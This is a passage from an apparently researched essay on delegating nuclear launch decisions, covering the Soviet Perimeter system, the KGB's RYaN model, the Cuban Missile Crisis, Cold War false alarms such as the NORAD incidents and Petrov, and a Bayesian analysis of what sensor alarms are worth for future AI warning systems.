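4. Command rockets took off and transmitted the launch order to the nuclear forces.

Accounts differ on how the check works. In one, the system tests whether the communications link is active, while in another it notifies the General Staff and waits for a response. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a hobbyist page and weak source, adds that the system would shut down if the link held and no further signs of attack appeared for 15 minutes to an hour.

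Sources disagree more about how automatic Perimeter was. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that it would launch missiles automatically after a nuclear attack. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls it "partially automatic" in an article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped perfect it, and says it went on combat duty in 1985. Horowitz notes that experts also dispute whether it was ever fully deployed. The partially automatic version seems more likely because it fits what is known from Yarynich. But the officer made the final decision only if he had to launch the command rockets himself; if they launched automatically when authority passed to him, he had little left to decide.

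In a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter's builders wanted to restrain their own side. They argued that a leader who knew the country could retaliate after his death would feel less pressure to fire on an uncertain warning. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". Yarynich had reason to describe his own work kindly, but the explanation fits the design, because the sensors were designed to detect explosions, which are much better evidence of an attack than a radar track.

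It also suggests why the Soviet Union would keep a person in the system. If certain retaliation mattered more than fast retaliation, the minutes an officer took to think would do little harm. He might also recognize a false alarm that the sensors could not, such as an accident at a Soviet weapons depot that cut the telephone lines. This is an inference from the design, and the builders may have had other reasons.

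Perimeter suited leaders who did not want to share their authority. American commanders held their instructions in peacetime, and the president had to trust them to judge when those instructions applied. A Soviet bunker officer would receive his authority only after a machine had detected signs of a nuclear explosion and a loss of communication with Moscow. Perimeter thus automated part of the judgement that American presidents left to generals.

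Perimeter's current condition is uncertain. A blog post, *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, translates a Russian news agency report under the headline that the system "has been modernized". The report draws on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces. The headline suggests that Perimeter still exists, but it is poor evidence of how much the system now does without people.

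### The KGB's model of Soviet weakness

RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a KGB programme for detecting preparations for an American first strike. Its computer model dates from the mid-1970s. According to the Board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model.

The model held 40,000 weighted data points on military, political and economic strength. The Board did not know what most of them were, but the data reportedly reflected what Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning agency supplied secret data on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

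The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold. The Politburo reportedly received results every month, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

Because the score measured Soviet power relative to American power, it could fall without the Soviet Union getting any weaker. It would have fallen from 45 to 40 if American power had grown by an eighth while Soviet power stood still. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority, so they would read a widening economic gap as a growing danger of war. The model could not test this mistaken assumption, and a better computer would not have changed that.

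Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB and later the country, seems to have been less sure of the assumption than his programme implied. In 1981 he told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting, and added, "Maybe I am wrong." On this occasion he feared losing parity and the political defeat that would follow. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, quotes the conversation.

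That fear nevertheless changed what the KGB did. Advisers persuaded Andropov that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind economically and scientifically, and in 1981 he made warning of a nuclear attack the agency's top priority. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) support the defector Oleg Gordievsky's description of this effort. Officers abroad had to watch for signs such as unusual activity in the White House car park, and to report alarming information even when they doubted it. These reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more. American intelligence later judged that the model's results may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

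It is less clear that the scores influenced any decision about using nuclear weapons. The Board thought leaders trained as engineers might find a numerical model especially convincing, but it found no sign that the military had tied the model to its operational plans or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores. A partly censored passage in the Board's report mentions a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the missing words may have qualified that claim or attributed it to somebody.

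East German files also raise doubts about how well the computing worked. By 1986 the programme had a catalogue of 292 warning signs, but Fischer finds no indication that anyone had ranked them or given them numerical weights. This need not contradict the Board's account, since the model of national power and the checklist for spies could have been separate tools. But Gordievsky placed a similar model in the defence ministry, so the model's location is uncertain. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, Wolf (1984) records a warning from Lev Shapkin, a KGB general speaking from Soviet experience, that computer projects might never work if their designers did not solve software and compatibility problems. Jones instead takes this as an East German jibe at Soviet computing.

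### How far fear led to delegation

Fear of losing the leadership explains the American instructions and Perimeter better than a wish to make threats believable does. Both governments kept their arrangements secret, and an automatic threat cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Scholars began to write about the American instructions only in the early 1980s, and the Pentagon didn't agree to release details until nearly two decades later.

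Horowitz argues that states take fewer risks with automation when they are confident they can retaliate, and the Soviet case fits this well. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union usually had only 15 to 18 percent of its missile submarines on patrol or in transit, and it knew from spies that the US Navy was good at tracking them. It kept none of its long-range bombers ready on the runway. The Board thought the KGB model would have shown Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, delivering only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required.

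The size of the arsenal does not easily explain the American case. By May 1964 the United States had 488 Minuteman missiles on alert and 208 Polaris missiles for its submarines, yet the orders Johnson had approved that spring still provided for all-out retaliation against two countries. A large arsenal did not settle who could order retaliation if the president were killed. By the time Johnson narrowed the orders, the Soviet Union had acquired a strong retaliatory force of its own. Burr believes this helped to change American minds, because an all-out response to an accident would now have invited an all-out reply.

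American presidents gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons to senior officers, not to machines, and except in air and sea defence they told those officers to try to reach the president first. Soviet leaders apparently let a machine determine when an officer would receive authority, and kept the score produced by the KGB's software out of their war plans. Some of this restraint may have come from the limits of the technology. The KGB could not get its software to work reliably, and a government that trusted its computers more might have delegated more to them.

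## Human judgement in the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 leaders and officers on both sides made decisions about nuclear weapons while afraid, tired and short of information. The crisis began when an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October, which he called a "quarantine". Six days later Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The evidence that Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, prevented nuclear war that week is weaker than popular accounts often suggest. Some less famous decisions are better evidence of what a machine would have done.

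### Why the missiles went to Cuba

Soviet and Cuban officials said the missiles were there to protect Cuba from an American invasion. American writers tended to doubt this until the release of files on Operation Mongoose, the covert American campaign against Fidel Castro's government. According to the National Security Archive, those files supported the view that defending Cuba was the main motive for deploying the missiles.

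Khrushchev also wanted to offset American superiority. According to *Cordon Of Steel*, a US Navy history, he realised that his missiles and bombers would be no match for American submarine-launched and land-based weapons once these were fully operational. Shorter-range missiles in Cuba could reach American cities that few of his long-range missiles could threaten. He pursued parity in an older way, by moving weapons closer to his rival rather than delegating decisions to a subordinate or a machine.

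The Soviet plan relied on secrecy and was badly thought out. The planners expected palm trees to hide the missiles. In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok describe how the general in charge of the missile division flew over Cuba in July 1962 and realised that there were too few trees.

### Kennedy and the air strike

Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October, and his first inclination was to bomb them. By the time he spoke to the public six days later, he had chosen the quarantine against the advice of his military chiefs. The Naval Review gives two of his reasons: an attack on Cuba might lead the Soviet Union to seize West Berlin or, at worst, to launch a nuclear strike on the United States.

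Kennedy had good photographs of the missile sites, but he did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba also had tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range and meant for the battlefield. The troops might have used them against an American landing force. The historian Sergey Radchenko told Meduza, in *Closer now than ever* (2024), that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, "went white" when he heard about the weapons at a conference years later.

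Kennedy had warned Moscow in September against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and his armed forces had plans for an air strike and an invasion. If he had turned the warning into a standing order to attack as soon as such missiles appeared, the bombers would have taken off within days, on the orders of people who did not know about the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons on the island. Better software would not have helped much, because no American sensor had found those weapons. Kennedy did not know about them either, but he avoided the danger because he worried about what the Soviet Union might do next, and the quarantine allowed him to wait and find out.

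Kennedy could change his mind because he had six days, whereas a president facing incoming missiles might have seven minutes. Nobody had attacked the United States, and the Soviet Union did not yet know that the Americans had found the missiles. He also tried to leave Khrushchev time. The U.S. Naval Institute's *25 years after blink* (1987) quotes him as wanting "to give our adversary room to move", and describes him as guided by the memory of how governments had stumbled into the First World War. He had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of the miscalculations that led to that war.

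### Khrushchev and the weapons on the island

Khrushchev's orders to his own forces were much more careful than the threats he was still making in public. When he realised that Kennedy was about to speak on 22 October, he forbade General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, to use any nuclear weapons. On 24 October he told an American visitor in Moscow that his submarines would sink American ships if they stopped and searched Soviet merchant vessels.

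Historians disagree about what Pliyev could have done before then. A draft order of 8 September would have let him use tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing, but nobody signed or sent it. Radchenko's own accounts differ. In the Meduza interview he spoke of Khrushchev withdrawing Pliyev's authority, which implies Pliyev had it. In an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he concluded that Pliyev probably had no such authority, but stressed how much depends on that "probably".

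If the draft had been in force, a general or a machine following it would have answered an invasion with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev tightened his control as the danger grew, whereas the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would let a president loosen control. Khrushchev had reason to fear an invasion that week, and a threat of automatic nuclear use might have helped to deter one, but he seems to have been more afraid of a war he hadn't ordered.

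On 26 October Castro sent Khrushchev a message that raised the possibility of a nuclear strike on the United States. According to Radchenko, Khrushchev was horrified and talked about it for days, asking whether Castro was out of his mind. Khrushchev had lost a son in the Second World War, and Radchenko thinks his experience of the war made him less willing to take risks once the gamble had gone wrong.

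On 28 October 1962 Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had worked out many of the details in private, so both governments could discuss a concession before either had to defend it in public. On 30 October Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader Antonin Novotny that "this time we really were on the verge of war", according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022). Khrushchev had an interest in making his retreat look necessary, but the remark fits his behaviour.

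### Two spy planes on 27 October

Neither leader fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October a U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole strayed over the far east of the Soviet Union because the northern lights had prevented its pilot from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. American presidents had delegated nuclear use most freely in air defence, so if the fighters had met, the decision to use a nuclear weapon might have been left to a pilot.

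The U-2 flew too high for the Soviet fighters to reach and eventually glided back to Alaska. Kennedy's reaction, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, was that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". Khrushchev complained the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. His restraint mattered, since he treated the flight as a provocation and not as the start of an attack. But the Soviet fighters were already following the usual rule for an intruder, and the U-2's altitude kept them from carrying it out.

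The same day, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile destroyed another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet generals on the island had ordered the shot without asking Moscow, after they could not reach Pliyev. Cuban gunners were also firing at low-flying American planes on Castro's orders.

On 23 October Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if hostile fire brought down a U-2, the air force would promptly attack the missile site most likely to be responsible. McNamara could give the order if the president was out of reach. A machine with those instructions would have needed to confirm only that a missile had destroyed a U-2. That happened on 27 October, and the machine would have bombed a site with a Soviet crew that evening, the day before Khrushchev gave way.

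Kennedy decided to wait. He did not know who had ordered the shot, and it mattered greatly whether Khrushchev had chosen to escalate or a general in Cuba had acted alone. The rule applied in either case. Waiting also carried fairly little risk, because the attack had killed one man and nobody expected a disarming strike on the United States to follow within minutes.

Kennedy held back, but he and his advisers expected to retaliate if the Soviets or Cubans fired on American planes again. The crisis was settled before he had to decide. His restraint is still the clearest example from that October of a person setting aside an instruction he had approved only days before. It is also much better documented than anything that happened on a submarine, because Kennedy was secretly recording the meetings.

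### Aboard submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Bay, in the far north of Russia, on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried 22 torpedoes, including one with a nuclear warhead that the US Navy did not know about. An extract from the historian Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, published by Marginal Revolution (2021), puts the warhead at 10 kilotons, enough to kill everyone within half a mile if it exploded over a city. At sea it would have threatened several ships. An American underwater test of a bomb twice as powerful raised waves of up to 94 feet.

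Khrushchev's ban of 22 October covered the nuclear weapons in Cuba. The submarine captains had separate oral instructions, which the National Security Archive describes as permission to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was travelling on B-59. The submarines were built for cold water, and in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* he describes temperatures of about 50°C in the compartments and 60 to 65°C near the diesel engines. Carbon dioxide rose to several times the normal limit, drinking water ran short and sailors fainted. Communication with Moscow was unreliable, so officers followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio.

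A diesel submarine has to come up regularly to recharge its batteries, and the US Navy's tactic was to follow it until it had to surface. American ships also dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent the procedure to Moscow on 24 October, describing "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", but the submarine captains later said they never received it. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception group on B-59, compared the noise to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer.

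By the evening of 27 October, B-59's batteries were almost flat and 14 surface ships were following it. Witnesses give different accounts of what happened next.

| Witness | Where he was | Reported order by the captain, Valentin Savitsky | Why no launch followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Inside B-59 | While still under water, to make the nuclear torpedo ready | Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
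| Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | None mentioned | Searchlights blinded Savitsky, who then saw that an aircraft was firing past the submarine |
| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | Not aboard B-59 | After surfacing, to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo | A signals officer blocked the stairway, and Arkhipov called Savitsky back and calmed him |

The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes Savitsky giving the order after hours of explosions and one blast much stronger than the rest. Exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, he summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo. He shouted that war might already have started and that "we will die, but we will sink them all", but then calmed down.

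In the version Ketov gave the historian Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012, the incident happened later, when the submarine was on the surface. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky thought the war had begun and turned to go below, but Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Ketov said the order never reached the torpedo officer.

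The two men contradict each other about where Savitsky's outburst happened and whether the torpedo officer heard of it, unless they were describing separate outbursts. Two other officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, later supported the claim that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but they didn't see the exchange on the conning tower. Some other captains in the flotilla doubted that he would have given such an order.

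Arkhipov's account, from a Moscow conference in 1997, is the only one by somebody who stood next to Savitsky on the tower. He describes 12 overflights and more than 300 shells. He says that after the first burst, Savitsky "could have instinctively, without contemplation" ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at them or past them. He does not say that he helped stop this, and he mentions nuclear weapons only to complain about a newspaper headline.

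His silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. He thought the newspaper story was part of a plot to discredit the Soviet armed forces, and the submarine commanders kept the incident quiet for decades. Their draft report of December 1962, which Arkhipov probably wrote, does not mention it. Radchenko hoped that documents the Russian defence ministry released in 2022 would settle the matter, but found nothing in them about it. He finds the evidence for Arkhipov's role unconvincing.

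Judging by the testimony, Savitsky more likely than not shouted something about using the nuclear torpedo, but it is much less clear that he would have fired it. Crew members still had to prepare the weapon, and even in Orlov's account, Savitsky changed his mind before they had finished.

### Whose consent Savitsky needed

In the best-known version of the story, three senior officers had to agree to a launch, and two said yes but Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* describes this as the usual account and warns that the details are controversial. In another version, the other submarines needed only two officers to agree, and B-59 needed a third because Arkhipov happened to be aboard.

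Orlov writes only that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and he mentions no vote or veto. Ketov describes Arkhipov calming a frightened colleague. Whatever the formal rule was, Arkhipov seems to have relied on his seniority and his manner. A navy could require three officers to agree on every vessel, but if Arkhipov's temperament saved the ships, the outcome depended on which submarine he had boarded on 1 October.

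A machine would not obviously have done worse than Savitsky. No American weapon had holed the hull, so a machine that could reliably detect this and followed the oral instructions exactly would not have launched. It also would not have been hot, exhausted or worried about disgracing the navy.

Arkhipov reports that the heat had damaged the submarine's seals and that water was seeping in, so a program that inferred a hit from nearby explosions followed by a leak could have been wrong. A broader rule would have been more dangerous. Arkhipov quotes written instructions that allowed a captain to use conventional weapons in the event of "an armed attack", and says that the decision depended on whether cannon fire from a plane counted as one. If the same wording had applied to the nuclear torpedo, 300 shells might well have met the condition. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov recognised that men who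 meant to sink the submarine would not be signalling to it.

Small obstacles gave the officers time. Under water, Savitsky could not fire the torpedo until the crew had prepared it. On the surface, a man and his equipment briefly blocked the stairway. The flat batteries may also have helped, because the submarine could hardly move and had little choice but to surface, where its officers could see what the Americans were doing. The officers signalled to the Americans to stop the provocations, recharged the batteries and slipped away the next day.

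### The argument about luck

Plokhy argues in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think* that luck did more than Kennedy's wisdom to save the world. The historian Martin Sherwin, writing for George Mason University, considers Kennedy's and Khrushchev's dislike of war essential but calls luck "the indispensable ingredient". Savranskaya (2005) concluded in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that difficult conditions and poor communications might more than once have led Soviet captains to consider using nuclear weapons. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, she thinks the US Navy would probably have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear depth charges.

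In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, Voorhees (2023) compares nine published accounts of B-59 and finds many contradictions. He concludes that nobody on board deserves the title of "the man who saved the world" and that good luck does not explain the peaceful outcome. His earlier book, *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*, argues that neither leader intended to start a nuclear war. Radchenko cites another historian's view that the chance of Savitsky's actions leading to nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

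Voorhees is probably right about Kennedy and Khrushchev. Their orders, as well as their later recollections, show that they feared war, and neither came close to ordering a nuclear attack. But this only partly answers Plokhy and Savranskaya, who are concerned about captains and pilots who might have acted without an order. The generals who destroyed Anderson's plane had just shown that officers in Cuba would fire without asking Moscow, though they used a conventional weapon. It is impossible to say how likely a nuclear torpedo was to start a general war, because nobody can know what Kennedy would have done after losing several ships.

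People also created the dangers that others had to deal with. Khrushchev sent the missiles, and American covert operations had helped persuade him that Cuba needed them. American pilots fired their guns close to a submarine whose crew had been under strain for weeks. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov corrected another person's mistake. That is a reason to value a second person on the tower, but it does not show that one officer alone would have been safer than a machine.

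Luck and judgement are also hard to separate. The blocked stairway was luck, but it would have made no difference if Arkhipov had also believed that the war had started. The U-2 over the Soviet far east escaped mainly because of its altitude. Kennedy's refusal to retaliate for Anderson's death owed least to luck. Unlike Savitsky, he had a working line to his own forces, advisers who disagreed with one another, and at least until the next morning to decide.

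## False alarms from 1979 to 1995 and what near misses can show

The missiles in Cuba were real, but in the best-known alarms of the following decades, warning systems showed attacks that were not happening, and people had to notice the error. These incidents are the closest historical match to a crew deciding whether to believe an AI system. Memos and a Senate report document the American incidents, while accounts of the Soviet and Russian ones rest mostly on interviews.

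### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Four American command posts received missile warnings: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup in Maryland. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that the satellites and the newest submarine-watching radars sent data to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed all the data and passed on the results. An officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with some of the raw data.

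When a detection looked odd, the duty officers held a "missile display conference" by telephone. In 1979 they held 1,544 for routine reasons and 78 for possible threats. A "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, and there were four between the start of 1979 and October 1980. The last step, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

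One of the four was on 3 October 1979, when William Odom, a White House military aide, got a call at four in the morning. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a west coast radar reporting with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. Under the rules, the duty officer should have called in the defense secretary and the national security adviser, but he held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had detected a falling rocket body.

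Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated attack appeared on the live displays. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulation actually came from software for testing NORAD's computers, and nobody could reproduce how it reached the displays. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for one.

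NORAD's staff at first treated the display as a mass attack, but doubts arose within about a minute. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Jimmy Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. The satellites showed nothing either. Officers dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that there was some scepticism from the start because tensions were low.

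Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that none had, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown was writing within two weeks of the false alarm and had the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

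Brown also told Carter that new rules for tests had made a recurrence impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more false events the following March. A computer at an unfinished radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one, and the next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers caught both errors quickly, and no forces reacted.

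The alarms of June 1980 came instead from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 within seconds. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Several minutes later, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that this count then rose to include 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

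Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers at every post rejected the data within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. Checking for a logical pattern would not have helped in November 1979, when the display did look like a recognisable attack, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes.

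Even so, the incident lasted 32 minutes. NORAD's own screens never showed the false data, and its staff could not see what their computer was sending out. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to close the matter. The conference also set off the usual precautions, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

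Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, the false missiles reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command was in the loop but had no decision to make, because his instructions were to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. His superiors later told him to check NORAD's data against the direct sensor data first under most conditions. According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs also ordered commanders that month not to move forces based on unconfirmed computer data.

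Starting engines is far short of launching missiles. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state that the computer worked like a burglar alarm and had no direct role in retaliation. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. That seems right for those two days in June, because nobody had called the conference that would have included the president.

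But people further from the sensors could be more convinced than the crews that an attack was real. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, retold a story he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was sure the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches.

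The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour and the numbers better. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president about an attack that every command post had dismissed, or was about to dismiss, as a false alarm.

Brown called the system fundamentally sound after the November alarm. After June, he told Carter that his confidence in the computers had weakened further, and he worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. He still insisted in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable action.

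### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported the launch of American missiles, five in the usual account. The common explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds and the sensors registered it as missile exhaust. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' command centre, called his superiors and said the alarm was false. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and nothing else confirmed the launch.

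Horowitz writes that if Petrov had trusted the machine, nuclear war "could have easily resulted". The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) calls the night a routine moment that the press turned into a legend. Its main witness, the retired Russian general Vasily Lata, says the satellites were still being tested and were not yet connected to the system for ordering retaliation. Petrov's duty was to report the alarm. A higher centre would check it against other sensors, and only a confirmed attack would be reported to the leaders.

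The article is polemical, and Lata may want to protect the reputation of Soviet command. He dwells on inconsistencies in Petrov's interviews, such as whether Petrov was allowed to use reports from the men watching the monitors. These inconsistencies matter less than the chain of command above Petrov. The computer sent its alarm upwards automatically, and the warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would all have assessed it.

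Soviet forces also planned mainly to retaliate after an attack had landed. If everyone had believed a false satellite alarm, it would probably have led to a preliminary command, which readied the forces to retaliate, but they would have launched missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Horowitz's "easily" therefore looks too strong.

Petrov still deserves credit. The system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment, and he contradicted the computer without knowing what his superiors would do. Nobody knows how they would have responded if he had confirmed the attack, in a year when the KGB was looking for signs of a first strike through its RYaN programme. His reasoning that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles was also less safe than it sounds, because Soviet leaders feared a small, fast strike meant to kill them, which might not have involved that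 many.

### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The danger was that each side would mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack, even though no sensor had failed.

Soviet air units had stopped routine flying. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes a memo by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. He wrote that on 9 November 1983 photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at a base in East Germany. Perroots chose not to raise the American alert level in response.

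Perroots had not seen the most alarming evidence when he made his decision. According to the National Security Archive, signals intelligence showed that one Soviet air army's alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In his 1989 memo, Perroots still thought he had chosen correctly, but further intelligence had made him much more worried about the Soviet alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" and found that officers had acted on instinct, without guidance about what such Soviet behaviour might mean.

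Perroots stayed calm partly because his information was incomplete, which complicates the idea that leaders need AI mainly to inform them more fully. If software had shown him the intercepts beside the photographs, he might have recommended matching the Soviet alert, and Soviet officers could have taken that as proof of an attack. He might instead have persuaded his superiors to call off the exercise. A program with a rule to match the other side's readiness could only have matched the alert.

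How close the two sides came to war is still disputed. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes the Board's view that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". A reply to the researcher Nate Jones on Unredacted objects that the Board had not researched its claim that the exercise included live mobilisation. American intelligence reports from the time also differed on how anxious Moscow was. Perroots's decision removed one possible step towards war, but even if he had decided otherwise, Soviet commanders would have needed their political leaders to authorise the use of the weapons.

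### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile fired from a submarine. The radar worked properly. The alarm occurred because Norway's advance notice to Russia had not reached the crews.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Operators tracking the rocket established within minutes that it was not heading for Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen. A Russian launch would have required an order from Yeltsin, and relations with the United States gave him little reason to expect an attack. His remark about the briefcase is weak evidence of how serious the moment was, since he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to appear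 in command.

Software could have helped here by comparing each detection with a list of announced launches, but only if somebody had entered the Norwegian notice.

### What an alarm is worth

How seriously to take an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a sensor catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days without one. Suppose also that the chance of attack on a quiet day is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 such days, there would be about 100 false alarms and one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly catch. An alarm on a quiet day would therefore mean about a 1 percent chance of attack.

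In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 100. Of 100,000 such days, 1,000 would bring an attack. The same sensor would catch 990 of those attacks and give 99 false alarms, so an alarm would mean a 91 percent chance of attack.

By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. An alarm from a second, independent sensor multiplies them by 990 again. On the quiet day, the two alarms together raise the odds from 1 in 100,000 to about 9.8 to 1, a 91 percent chance of attack.

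The second multiplication is valid only if a false alarm in one sensor makes a false alarm in the other no more likely. If the two share a weakness, the quiet-day result falls quickly:

| How often the second sensor repeats a false alarm by the first | Chance of attack when both give an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

A president who hears that two systems agree cannot tell which row applies. If a shared fault occurs half the time, the second alarm adds almost no information.

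If the second sensor detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100, because the sensor would miss only 1 percent of attacks. On a quiet day, the chance of an attack is then 1 in 10,000, and an officer can safely dismiss the alarm, as officers did in 1979. In the crisis, the chance falls from 91 percent to 9 percent, which is still a risk few presidents would feel able to ignore. The assumed false-alarm rate is also lower than the real one. Four threat assessment conferences were held in 21 months, or one on about 0.6 percent of days, and none of them involved an attack.

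In June 1980, officers saw a mismatch between the sensor readings and the computer's output, which appeared on the same boards. An AI system that reported only a single combined score would have hidden this mismatch. A learned model might also use a satellite alarm to decide how faint a radar echo can be and still count as a missile, so the radar's "confirmation" would partly repeat the satellite's error. The test data of November 1979 would be especially dangerous for a model trained on simulated attacks, because the data would look just like what the model had learned to recognise.

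Engineers can avoid some of this by processing each sensor separately and showing every result beside the combined one. They would also have to keep political tension out of the sensor score, or at least disclose that the score includes it. Otherwise, a president could count the same crisis twice by raising an estimate that the software had already raised because of it.

### Near misses as evidence

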